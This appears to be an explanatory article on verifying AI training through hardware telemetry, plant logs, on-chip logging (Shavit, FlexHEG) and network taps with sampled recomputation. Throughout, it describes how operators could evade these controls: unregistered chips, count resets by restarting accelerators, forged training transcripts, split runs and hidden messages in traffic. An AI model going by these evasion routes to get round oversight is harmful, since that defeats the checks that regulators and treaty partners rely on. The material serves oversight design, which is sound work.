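# Monitoring and data logging for AI hardware and industrial control systems

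## What AI data centers and their plant record

An AI data center is a building or group of buildings that houses large numbers of computer chips and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Companies use these sites to train AI models, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers through a very long series of calculations on large amounts of data, and to run the finished models for users. Most of the calculations happen on accelerators, chips built for AI computation, of which the graphics processing unit (GPU) is the most common. Nearly all the equipment on the site produces records as it works. The chips count their own activity, the servers record temperature and power draw, the scheduling software keeps a list of jobs, and the controllers for the pumps and switchgear store sensor readings.

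*Literature study on Operational Data Analytics frameworks in large-scale computing infrastructures* (Suman, Chu and Iosup, 2026) describes how operators monitor the facility, hardware, software and applications, mostly to save energy and improve performance. The same data interests outsiders who want to oversee AI development, such as regulators, auditors and states that might one day agree to limit the size of models anyone may train.

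Researchers in this kind of oversight call the equipment's operator the "prover" and the party that checks its claims the "verifier". A prover might claim, for example, that a site spent March answering users' questions and trained no models. The verifier can test this claim with telemetry, meaning regular measurements such as power draw, and with logs, which are time-stamped records of events such as the start of a job, a login or a change to a program. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a research dataset, contains both. It covers 1,788 runs of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and 405 runs that served a model, with a power reading for every GPU every 100 milliseconds and a time-stamped list of what the software was doing. The telemetry shows only that power rose or fell, so a reader needs the log to match each change to an event.

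### Why overseers look at the hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that computing hardware is easier to oversee than the other ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. The hardware is detectable because a large training run needs thousands of specialized chips in buildings that can cover several football fields, cost up to several billion dollars, and require permits and a large allocation of power. The paper cites an estimate that only around 140 data centers above 100 megawatts existed in 2023.

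Hardware is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. A chip running one job also cannot run another at the same time. But once someone has published code or data, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

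The third property is that hardware is quantifiable. A verifier can count chips and look up their speed, and from there estimate the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that serve as the unit of training computation:

total FLOP ≈ number of accelerators × peak FLOP per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds of running time

In round numbers, 10,000 accelerators, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of that rate, perform about 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day. They would need 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" and adds further duties. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has set up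 an independent technical means of checking them.

The case for hardware oversight has weaknesses. An operator could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site, though *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that nobody had yet demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer. A more serious problem is that finding a data center does not reveal which models are inside it. Identifying them would require the owner to monitor and report how the computers are used, which raises privacy concerns. Hardware oversight is also less effective for the use of models than for their training, since a single copy of a finished model can run on relatively few chips. Ansari adds that training spread over several locations and more efficient algorithms both weaken the link between visible hardware and capability.

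### One training run, layer by layer

When a developer starts a training run on several thousand GPUs, the request goes first to the job scheduler, the program that decides which servers work on which job. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (2021), which comes from a research cluster at MIT, shows that a scheduler typically records a job number, the time of submission, the servers that ran the job, its time limit, its final state and the identity of any user who ended it. A verifier can get the chip count and running time for the calculation above from these records. They are much less informative about a job's purpose, because the person who submits the job chooses its name and the scheduler cannot check it.

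Each GPU then works through its share of the data, exchanges results with the others, and starts the next round. NVIDIA, the dominant maker of these chips, documents counters for how busy the chip's memory and computing engines are, including the circuits that multiply the large tables of numbers used in AI. Other counters measure traffic between the chip and its neighbors. These figures are averages over an interval and do not identify the code that produced them. NVIDIA also advises engineers to pause the collection of these counters while they use certain diagnostic tools, so a gap in the record can have an innocent cause. NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers* lists each chip's serial number and unique ID among the available values, so an individual chip can be tracked through the records. Manufacturers designed the counters for debugging, and Ansari points out that they are a weak defense against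 an operator who wants to falsify them. Several researchers have therefore proposed purpose-built logs on the chip.

Every server also contains a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff monitor and manage the machine remotely. *Run your HPC jobs in Eco-Mode* (2024) reports that the Italian supercomputer Marconi100 took each server's power readings from this controller. These readings do not pass through the software that runs the job, so tampering with that software alone would not falsify them.

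GPUs exchange results through network switches, which count the traffic on each port. According to Uptime Institute's *DCIM past and present*, data center management software can collect network performance data over a standard protocol and use it to find faulty connections. Ordinary port counters record only traffic volumes and errors. Capturing the content of the traffic requires different equipment.

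Power meters sit at several points between the server and the grid. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) explains that training alternates between high-power computing and low-power communication about once a second, and that a meter for the whole facility can pick up this cycle. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that big clusters may shed 80–95% of their load in a fraction of a second at the end of an iteration and, less predictably, when the run saves its progress or hits a fault. An ordinary cloud data center runs millions of small jobs at once, so its total load changes gradually over minutes or hours.

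*Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes the same rhythm in data from the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems that grid operators use to watch their networks. When one run spans several campuses on separate substations, the load at every campus follows the same cycle. Published accounts differ somewhat on the shape of this cycle, which matters less to a verifier than the fact that it repeats. Kimpson and colleagues treat the exchange of results as the low point, while the grid study describes a brief spike when the chips synchronize.

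Almost all of this electricity turns into heat, which the cooling plant has to remove, so the last layer of records comes from the plant's controllers. Marconi100 is again the fullest public example of all these layers together. *M100 ExaData* (Borghesi, Di Santi and colleagues, 2023) provides 934 days of its monitoring data from more than 980 servers, totaling 49.9 terabytes before compression. The 573 metrics break down as follows.

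| Source | Metrics | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software for the servers | 177 | Activity and energy use of components, including each GPU |
| Cooling controller | 164 | Valves and pumps of the liquid cooling circuit |
| Baseboard management controllers | 104 | Sensors in each server, including power |
| Job scheduler | 54 | Aggregated data on the state of the scheduler |
| Power multimeters | 37 | Power use of equipment in different rooms |
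| Air-conditioning units | 25 | Operation of the units in the machine room |
| Weather service | 10 | Conditions at the site |
| Alarm system | 1 | Faults that administrators track |
| Job table | 1 | One entry per job: times, resources requested and used |

Marconi100 was a general scientific machine, so the proportions at a commercial AI site may differ. Its cooling controller supplied more metrics than the servers' management controllers did, though the cooling system was duplicated and the collector read both of its identical operator panels. The list has no separate entry for network switches.

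### How a programmable controller works

The cooling controller in that table is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and drives equipment. Car makers were the first to adopt PLCs, replacing hard-wired relays because a program is easier to change than wiring. Siemens advertises its PLCs as a way to connect compute, power and cooling in AI data centers. PLCs are a type of operational technology, which the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. An industrial control system consists of the controllers, sensors, operator screens and networks that together run a plant.

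A PLC works in a loop. It reads its inputs, runs its program on those values, writes the results to its outputs and begins again, usually many times a second. For example, a PLC might control a water circuit with a target temperature, or set point, of 30°C. If it reads 31.2°C on one pass, the program calculates that a valve should open a little further, and the PLC sends that command. The PLC reads the temperature again on each pass, so if a training run has just started and the servers are giving off more heat, the valve keeps opening over the following minutes until the temperature settles.

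The values in this loop are process readings. A PLC normally overwrites them on every pass, so they are lost unless another computer collects and stores them, usually in a database called a historian. A separate event log records that someone logged in, loaded a new program, stopped the controller or acknowledged an alarm, though how much of this a controller keeps varies widely by model. Process readings can help a verifier judge how hard the computers were working, and the event log can help show whether someone interfered with the controller that produced those readings.

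*M&V Guidelines*, written by Traber, Greenberg and colleagues for the US Department of Energy, lists what a data center's control system can usefully track: the power demand of the computers, the running time and status of the cooling equipment, and both the set points and the actual values for temperature, pressure and flow. It gives 15, 30 or 60 minutes as typical intervals between readings. If training runs at one iteration a second, 900 iterations pass between readings taken 15 minutes apart. Such a record could plausibly show that a site went from idle to full load on a certain afternoon and stayed there for six weeks, but not the one-second cycle of training. Borghesi and colleagues note that temperature readings every ten minutes capture changes in rooms and servers but miss those in individual components. Published proposals for AI oversight concentrate on chips and networks, and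 the idea that plant records can provide evidence about training is still largely an inference from industrial practice of this kind.

### Commitments and attestation

A record is of little use to a verifier if the prover can rewrite it before handing it over. A cryptographic commitment addresses this. The prover runs the record through a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint, and gives the verifier the fingerprint straight away while keeping the record private. Suppose that a log entry holds the number of training jobs on a given day, and that the prover later changes it from 2 to 1. The standard function SHA-256 gives fingerprints that begin:

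`2` → `d4735e3a265e…` (handed over on the day)
`1` → `6b86b273ff34…` (calculated from the record shown later)

The two do not match, so the verifier knows that the record has changed. A real scheme would mix a secret random number into the entry, because otherwise the verifier could hash 0, 1, 2 and so on until one matched. No such scheme helps if the entry was false when the prover committed to it.

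Attestation addresses doubts about the machine rather than the data. It is a statement by hardware about its own identity or the software it is running, signed with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The verifier checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer vouches for. A serial number that monitoring software reads has no such signature, so anyone who controls the software could substitute a different number.

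### Four questions for any record

A verifier can ask the same four questions about a GPU counter, a scheduler entry or a pump reading: who made it, who could have changed it, what it reveals about the work, and what it misses.

Most of the records described above come from the prover's own equipment, but some come from other companies. The grid company keeps its own telemetry. Ansari notes that when a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider already records chip-hours, power draw and network use for billing and fraud detection. Kimpson and colleagues favor a power meter outside the operator's control because, in their view, logs on the chip and devices that copy network traffic both require trust in hardware that the operator controls.

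Who could have changed a record depends on every system it passes through. At Marconi100, the cooling data went from the PLC through an operator panel, a collector and a database into a published file. Borghesi and colleagues cut time stamps to the nearest second, replaced job and user numbers with random integers, and dropped most of the administrators' comments for privacy. An automated translation may also have carried over inconsistencies from an older power database. These changes were honest, but a dishonest operator would have the same opportunities to alter the data. Connections to outside networks give more people access. In a 2023 Uptime Institute survey, nearly half of operators had enabled remote monitoring of critical plant systems, and 12% of those had also enabled remote control, which gives intruders a possible route in.

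Most monitoring layers show the scale and timing of computing work much more readily than its purpose. Kimpson and colleagues state that their meter detects a periodic schedule, and that other loads with a similar cycle would also trigger it. Comparing layers can narrow the possibilities. If the scheduler lists no job on a thousand servers while the meter shows them at full power, the operator has a discrepancy to explain, even though neither record identifies the job.

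Omissions are harder to deal with, partly because many of them are routine. Borghesi and colleagues found that data centers often do not store sensor data, or they display it live and then discard it, or they scatter it among different teams' databases. Their own collection has gaps from periods when the monitoring system was down. A record also covers only the equipment connected to it. If a developer splits a training run between two cloud companies, each company records only its own part.

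## Designs for logs kept by the AI chip

An accelerator's ordinary counters are too easy to falsify to serve as evidence against its operator. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a log for inspectors who do not trust the operator. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The log should let inspectors tell, without seeing the operator's models or code, whether a company or a state used many accelerators for a training run that broke an agreed rule, such as a ceiling on total FLOP or a ban on certain training data. Later designs borrow from this one.

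### Shavit's scheme, step by step

A large model has too many weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a portion of them, often millions or billions of values, and updates it at every training step. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (the low-level code that controls the device) briefly freezes the chip at random moments, copies its portion of the weights to the operator's storage, and computes a hash of that portion. The firmware then either writes the hash to memory that no other program can change, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The moments have to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just beforehand.

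The hash reveals nothing about the model, but it commits the operator, who must later produce matching weights and explain how training arrived at them. The explanation is a training transcript, which consists of the run's settings (including the random seed), the training data in order, and checkpoints (copies of the full weights saved during the run). A different, innocent run is extremely unlikely to produce the same portion of weights. Even a portion with only a million values, each either 0 or 1, would have 2^1,000,000 possible versions.

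The operator first gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript. To check the transcript, they use a small cluster of chips that both trust and that has no outside connection. The operator loads the transcript itself onto the cluster, which reruns a few stretches of training between neighboring checkpoints. The verifier then learns whether the results roughly match the recorded checkpoints and whether the run broke a rule.

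This check is the least finished part of the scheme. Shavit adapted it from proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 for proving who trained a model. Other researchers have since found ways to forge transcripts that pass the original test. A dishonest operator is also harder to catch than a thief who claims someone else's model, because the operator has the true transcript to work from and might spend more on a forgery than the training cost. Shavit suggests that operators commit to their settings and data before training starts, when nobody can know which weights the chip will record. This does not obviously work for training methods that generate their data during the run.

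Another trick is to report one long run as several short ones, each starting from the final weights of the one before. To prevent this, the rules could require every run to start from random weights that a known generator produces from a short seed, so that the verifier can reproduce them.

Inspectors then examine a random sample of the operator's chips, on site or after the operator ships the servers to a neutral location. They compare each chip's serial number with the one they asked for, read the stored hashes and look for physical tampering. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections, but most such attacks cause damage that is hard to hide from a later inspection.

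Inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, so the scheme also needs a directory of every chip's owner. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make the required kind of chip. Shavit proposes that a consortium of governments monitor these factories, follow each chip to its first owner and record every later resale or loss. The inspections also test the directory, because an owner who has secretly sold a chip cannot present it.

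### How many chips to inspect

Suppose that a fraction f of an operator's chips took part in a forbidden run. An inspector who picks one chip at random has a chance of 1 − f of picking an uninvolved one. For k independent picks, the chance that all of them are uninvolved is (1 − f)^k, which gives:

chance of finding at least one involved chip = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If the run used 1% of the owner's chips (f = 1%) and inspectors check 300 (k = 300), the chance of missing every involved chip is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the inspectors succeed about 95% of the time. As long as the run used 1% of the chips, 300 inspections give the same assurance for 10,000 chips as for a million. However, a run of a given size uses a smaller fraction of a larger stock, so inspectors must check more chips to detect the same run at a larger owner.

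Shavit calculates f from the size of the run. A run of H FLOP that lasts T days needs at least H/(aT) chips, where a is the number of FLOP each chip performs per day. If the owner has C chips, f is H/(aTC). A chip holds evidence of the run only if it recorded a snapshot during that time. If the firmware takes snapshots at random, r times a day on average, the chance that a chip has at least one after t days is 1 − e^(−rt). Shavit assumes one snapshot every ten days, which gives 95% after a month. In the example above, this lowers the chance of detection only from 95.1% to 94.3%.

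The number of inspections needed over the length of the run, for a chance of detection p and monitoring periods of t days, is then:

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−rt)))

For example, a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP spread over a year would occupy 314 NVIDIA H100 accelerators at full speed. If the owner has 100,000 H100s, f is 0.314%, or 0.298% after allowing for chips without a snapshot. Detecting the run with 90% probability then requires 771 inspections a year. Shavit gives the following results for three sizes of run, with a 90% chance of detection within 30 days of the run's end.

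| Size of run (FLOP) | Inspections a year, owner of 1,000 chips | Owner of 100,000 chips | Owner of 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ | Too few chips for the run | 60 | 6,020 |

The scheme therefore suits the largest runs and is impractical for small ones. The figures assume that every chip runs at its full rated speed, which is the best case for a cheater. At 40% of that speed, the same run would need two and a half times as many chips and would be easier to find. However, a snapshot taken before the run reaches H shows only permitted training, so the guarantee applies only to runs of at least 2H. A verifier who wants to catch smaller violations can set H at half the legal limit.

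An operator gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because each chip then goes through more rounds of sampling. Shavit estimates that this raises the chance of escaping detection by less than 5%. Splitting the run among several owners is a better way to evade detection if the verifier audits only one of them, so Shavit proposes sampling from all the world's chips as if they had a single owner. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had 280 in 2021.

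### What the sampling formula assumes

The formula fails if an operator trains only on chips missing from the directory, because f is then zero among the chips that inspectors can draw, and extra inspections do not help. Shavit notes that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of accelerators by 2023, many without the necessary security features. Some registered chips would also need exemptions, because the firmware has no simple way to distinguish AI training from other work such as climate modeling. Until it does, the guarantee covers only the chips that the operator agrees to have monitored.

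The chip must also run firmware that records snapshots. To ensure this, chips must reject any firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, and the manufacturer must sign only versions that record snapshots. NVIDIA once used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its GPUs. An operator might still install the logging version just before an inspection, so the chip may have to attest earlier that it is running that version. If the manufacturer colludes with the operator, or an attacker compromises the firmware without leaving traces, an inspector could examine an involved chip and find nothing.

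Finally, the records have to last until someone inspects them. A hash on the chip is useless if the operator has lost the weights and the transcript behind it, and a single checkpoint may take terabytes. An operator could blame missing records on a disk failure. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit, but the scheme would still need a rule for accidental losses.

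### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

Other designs change what the chip records or move the recording to a different device. The cheapest option is to adapt existing counters. Ansari reports that the H100 has a counter for floating-point operations, and that engineers could add logic to stop the chip when the count reaches a maximum set by a license. This counter would give the verifier the number of operations directly, whereas a snapshot gives a sample of the work. But the count does not identify which model the operations were used for, and the existing counters are accessible through ordinary firmware interfaces.

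*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, which adds a second, much simpler processor. This "guarantee processor" sits between the accelerator and the outside world, inside the same tamper-proof enclosure. It reads what goes in and out, checks the work against a rule, and signs a statement such as "this model took less than X FLOP" without revealing the exact figure. The processor's design would be public so that rival states could each search it for backdoors.

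A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), develops the engineering details. Petrie and Aarne prefer to put the processor on the path that data must take into and out of the accelerator, because the verifier then needs to know less about the accelerator's internal workings. The processor could replace the network interface controller, the component that connects an accelerator to the wider network. Amazon already substitutes its own version in some NVIDIA systems. Unlike a network tap, which only copies traffic, such a component could also read the accelerator's memory and hold back data. However, a processor there would not directly observe most of the data exchanged between neighboring chips. An H100 exchanges about 900 gigabytes a second with its neighbors over a dedicated link, compared with 128 over the connection that leads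 to the wider network.

The guarantee processor could also repeat a random part of the accelerator's calculations to confirm that the accelerator did the work it reported. NVIDIA's Blackwell chip has 192 computing units, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that repeating one unit's calculations would take about 1/192 of the chip's computing power. That is still a lot of computing power for a processor meant to be small and simple enough to audit.

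The enclosure can be tamper-evident or tamper-responsive. A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it, which is enough if inspectors come regularly and only need to verify past use. A tamper-responsive enclosure responds to tampering by erasing the keys the processor uses to sign its statements, and could also destroy the accelerator by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and Aarne would start with tamper-evident enclosures because they are simpler and could use the kinds of seals and cameras used in nuclear monitoring.

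The computer scientist David Dalrymple originally conceived of FlexHEG devices that would enforce the rules so reliably that no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, now think this is unlikely to be feasible, at least at first. They expect early versions to need occasional physical inspections, and therefore a registry of owners and locations like the one Shavit's scheme needs. FlexHEG would provide more detailed statements about each chip than that scheme.

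### Certificates for each workload

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to keep logs using security features inside the AI chip. The chip signs a certificate stating how it produced a result, for example that a trained model came from a particular program and dataset, or that a piece of text came from a particular model.

Petrie and Aarne explain how the company EQTY Lab records the software and data used in a computing job. The server's main processor and GPU use built-in security keys to sign a record of the software present at the start, and a temporary key signs any program or data that the operator loads later. If an auditor receives the software and data, the signatures are evidence that the machine used only those files for the job. The operator could avoid disclosing the files by having an automated check examine them and sign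 only its conclusion.

A valid certificate does not rule out a second job with no certificate, because the operator could delete a record or run software that never creates one. Baker and colleagues suggest that secure boot, a feature that makes a chip start only with approved firmware, may solve this if it is permanent and the approved firmware issues a certificate for everything it runs. The firmware would also have to recognize a model's weights even when the operator has disguised them, which nobody has yet shown how to do reliably.

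A more basic objection to any log inside the accelerator is that the same chip runs the workload and produces the evidence about it. Better security can slow the chip or delay its release, so the manufacturer has a commercial reason to accept weaker security. A hardware flaw usually lasts for the life of the chip, while a flaw in an external device can be fixed by replacing a much cheaper part. Baker and colleagues therefore treat on-chip records as one of six layers of evidence. The other five are external network taps, external sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

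### Counting FLOP across many chips

Legal limits on training computation apply to a model, but each accelerator can count only its own operations. Adding up every counter at a site would include unrelated jobs, and asking the operator which chips worked on which job would mean relying on the operator's word again. A developer could claim that 80% of its site was answering users' questions when the whole site was training one model.

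Petrie and Aarne propose sending the count with the data. A record of every operation would be too large, since it would grow by about a gigabyte a second on 100,000 accelerators. Instead, each guarantee processor keeps a short list with one total per accelerator.

1. The operator switches each accelerator off and on again, which clears its memory.
2. The guarantee processor creates a new session number for the accelerator and sets its count to zero.
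3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another one, the guarantee processor attaches its whole list.
4. The receiving processor adds any accelerators that are new to its own list. For those already on it, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

The last step prevents double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back.

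| Event | With one running total | With a list by accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A has 2,000 | A has {A: 2,000} |
| B receives the result and performs 1,000 | B has 3,000 | B has {A: 2,000, B: 1,000} |
| A receives B's result | A has 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A has {A: 2,000, B: 1,000} = 3,000 |

The true figure is 3,000. With a single total, B's figure already includes A's first 2,000 operations, so A counts them twice. With the list, A already has an entry for itself, so it doesn't add those operations again. An accelerator's count only rises during a session, so the higher number is the more recent one and is safe to keep. A list for a million accelerators would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange.

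The total includes all the work that could have influenced the data, including earlier work on the same accelerator since it was last switched on, so it is closer to an upper limit than to an exact figure. However, it can miss work whose results were never sent on, such as failed attempts at generating training examples. It also depends on each accelerator's own count, which might come from performance counters, an analysis of the programs it ran, or a rough estimate based on power use. Any error in that count carries over into the total.

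Data from outside creates a larger loophole. An operator could train a model up to the limit, save its weights, restart the accelerators and load the weights as if they were ordinary training data. The count would begin again at zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring either an auditor's confirmation of where outside data came from or a long wait before it is used. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and a wait of three months, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP through ten restarts would take at least 30 months. The wait would delay honest developers who want to use fresh data, and small amounts of data might have to be exempt.

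Totals of this kind could also support a claim that no run exceeded the limit. If a data center's signed records account for its entire capacity, and none belongs to a run above the limit, then no such run took place on those chips. Petrie and colleagues point out that this guarantee covers only the monitored equipment. An operator could move a model to unmonitored chips and train it further there, or combine several models that each stayed below the limit.

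### How ready the designs are

Ansari's April 2026 review sorts 20 mechanisms for hardware oversight into four levels of readiness. Ansari based the ratings on published documents, not tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Several mechanisms appear at more than one level because a simple version is further along than a secure one.

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
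| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud billing records; workload classification with cooperative operators; coarse power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; cloud access control; export controls; licensing based on reports |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Workload classification that resists deception; identity checks on cloud customers; location tracking by software; chip registry; attestation with commercial hardware; external limits on networking; controls on chipmaking equipment |
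| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without working prototypes | On-chip FLOP metering; attestation of whole workloads; proof-of-training, including Shavit's scheme; FlexHEG claims; attestation that resists states; off-switches in hardware; remote disablement; licensing enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | A concept without a clear path to a product | Joint cryptographic control of training runs; limits on networking built into the chip; remote disablement, for political reasons |

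Nearly every design in this section falls into the third group. Ansari cites Barnett and colleagues' finding that no functional prototype of on-chip metering exists. Ansari adds that a guarantee processor would have to handle all the accelerator's traffic, and that nobody has published figures on how much this would slow the accelerator.

A third approach, by Petrie, would scatter about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each would count down an allowance and stop its part of the chip when the allowance ran out. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100, but Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for defenses against attackers who measure or disturb the power supply. Ansari recommends using adapted counters for domestic regulation, where operators have reasons to cooperate, and developing enclosed guarantee processors for treaties. Even a successful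 design would need years of further work to reach most chips.

Some of the parts exist. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that takes detailed power measurements from outside the accelerator, though this is far from a secure FLOP counter. According to Baker and colleagues, a limited version of workload certificates has been available as open-source software since 2023.

Chip makers have gone furthest with security features that they sell to cloud customers. According to Ansari, the features on NVIDIA's H100 are a secret key fused into the chip at the factory, secure boot, and signed attestation reports. NVIDIA built them to protect customers who share a data center, and they do not protect the GPU from an owner who attacks it physically. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne described NVIDIA's release as an early version that worked within a single server, whereas a large training run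 needs thousands of chips. They also note that each NVIDIA GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small control processors, at least one of which can access the chip's memory. A firmware update might turn one of these processors into a logging device without new hardware, but NVIDIA would have to write or approve the update.

The same attestation features could help keep a chip directory accurate by checking where chips are. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs and returns it, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than about 1,500 kilometers away. Ansari rates the software version of this method as near-term and reports an estimate that several dozen servers could run it. The measurement is usually precise only to the country. It could show that someone had moved a chip abroad,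 but not which of two data centers in the same region it was in, or what it was computing.

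## Designs for recording network traffic and rerunning samples

A log on the accelerator is useful only if the verifier trusts a chip that the prover may have designed, built or had years to study. Other designs leave the accelerator unchanged and record the data passing through the network cables around it. The verifier then checks this record by recomputation, rerunning a sample of the recorded work to see whether it gives the recorded result. Shavit's inspectors would also rerun parts of a training run, but would depend on hashes from the chip's own firmware.

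### Why designers moved the record off the chip

The most detailed public plan for recording network traffic and rerunning samples is Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit. It assumes an agreement between rival states such as the US and China. Each side wants to catch the other cheating but fears that the other will use the monitoring equipment to steal its secrets.

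Neither state could easily confirm that a chip from the other was free of sabotage. Researchers have altered a chip's behavior by changing the distribution of impurities in its silicon during manufacture. They added no components and didn't change the layout, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the alteration. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, but according to Cankaya, they failed at anything more complex than extremely minimal chips.

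The other reason is time, because new AI hardware takes years to reach data centers and Cankaya wants equipment that operators can add to existing sites within weeks or months. Network taps are already common in other industries. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse, for example, used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and time-stamp trading traffic, which financial rules require it to record.

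The plan uses many chips, but the two sides never have to trust the same one. Each relies on its own computers and compares their outputs with the other side's. They share only enclosures and simple optical components, such as data diodes and the splitters that copy light from one fiber into two. A splitter can be as simple as two fused strands of glass, and either side can send one to a laboratory to check that it contains nothing else.

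In exchange, the plan depends heavily on physical security. Guards, cameras or sensors would have to watch the building's perimeter, everyone who enters, and the cables that connect the taps. Cankaya treats tamper-evident seals only as a helpful addition, because nobody can be sure what a capable state could do to a device with unsupervised access.

### Where the taps go

A data center usually has separate networks for different kinds of traffic. The frontend network carries users' requests, the model's answers, file transfers and staff logins. The backend networks carry the much larger volumes of numbers that accelerators exchange during a calculation, and data moving to and from storage. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya considers taps most viable on the links to the outside world, where data volume is low. Taps inside the data center would probably have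 to be installed in phases.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a tap on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap would hash the traffic so that an auditor could ask for the original data later. It would have to handle millions of packets (the small units in which networks send data) every second. The design must also prevent the prover from hiding significant amounts of information in the traffic, and the verifier from extracting the prover's secrets from the tap.

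The later working draft allows a smaller perimeter, which for inference (running a finished model) could enclose a pod of a few hundred accelerators. Everything entering or leaving the pod would pass through a tap and an "active warden", a device that rewrites packet headers and evens out timing to remove hidden messages. The tap would be a fixed circuit that only groups and hashes packets, because a device without software leaves an attacker little to exploit. Cankaya knows of no commercial product that does this at full network speed, and nobody has built a warden with its logic fixed in hardware.

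### One request from start to finish

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to translate a letter, and the operator has declared that the pod runs an approved model called M. The numbers below are invented, but the steps follow Cankaya's plan.

1. The letter enters the pod over the frontend cable, and the translation leaves the same way. The tap copies both, along with other customers' requests and a software update that happens to be passing.
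2. The tap divides the traffic into groups of packets and hashes each group. The letter and its translation fall into groups 70,001 to 70,040, but the tap has no way to identify where they begin or end.
3. The hashes leave the building over a fiber, and a splitter gives the prover and the verifier the same signal. Both store the hashes and note when they arrived. The tap adds no time stamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message.
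4. The prover hashes its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent out only the correct hashes. It keeps the traffic itself and writes a manifest, which is a list of claims such as "groups 70,001 to 70,040 contain one request to model M and the answer".
5. Six weeks later, the verifier picks groups 70,001 to 70,040 at random. This challenge travels through a data diode into an isolated room inside the prover's data center.
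6. The prover loads the stored traffic for those groups into the room, together with the manifest entry and the technical details needed to repeat the calculation.
7. The room contains three small clusters with different hardware and software. The prover trusts one, the verifier another, and a third party the last. Each cluster hashes the traffic, compares the results with the hashes from step 3, and reassembles the letter and its translation.
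8. Each cluster runs model M on the letter again. A small secure computer sends the letter to a faster accelerator but holds back the recorded translation, so the accelerator cannot simply return a copy. The small computer then compares the new translation with the recorded one.
9. If they match, other software checks the work against the agreed rules: whether M is on the list of approved models, whether the job was inference or training, and whether the customer's request was a forbidden use.
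10. The clusters compare their verdicts. If all three agree, a message in a format that both sides chose beforehand goes to the prover and the verifier. When there is no problem, it may contain only the hashes that the verifier asked about.

The verifier now knows that this sample passed, but has not seen the letter, the translation or the model.

Suppose instead that the pod was secretly running another model, N. If the prover supplies the real traffic, the hashes match in step 7, but model M produces a different translation in step 8. If the prover replaces N's translation with one from M, the rerun succeeds but the hashes no longer match. Naming N in the manifest would also fail, because N is not on the approved list.

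### What a failed check means

A record that is missing or has the wrong hash counts as a failure by the prover. A rerun that gives a different result is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a false claim, a software fault or a stray error in a chip's memory. If the three clusters disagree, the room releases no verdict and the two sides investigate. A malicious verifier could cause such disagreements on purpose, because the absence of a verdict conveys one bit of information. Cankaya therefore suggests an agreed limit on the number of faults.

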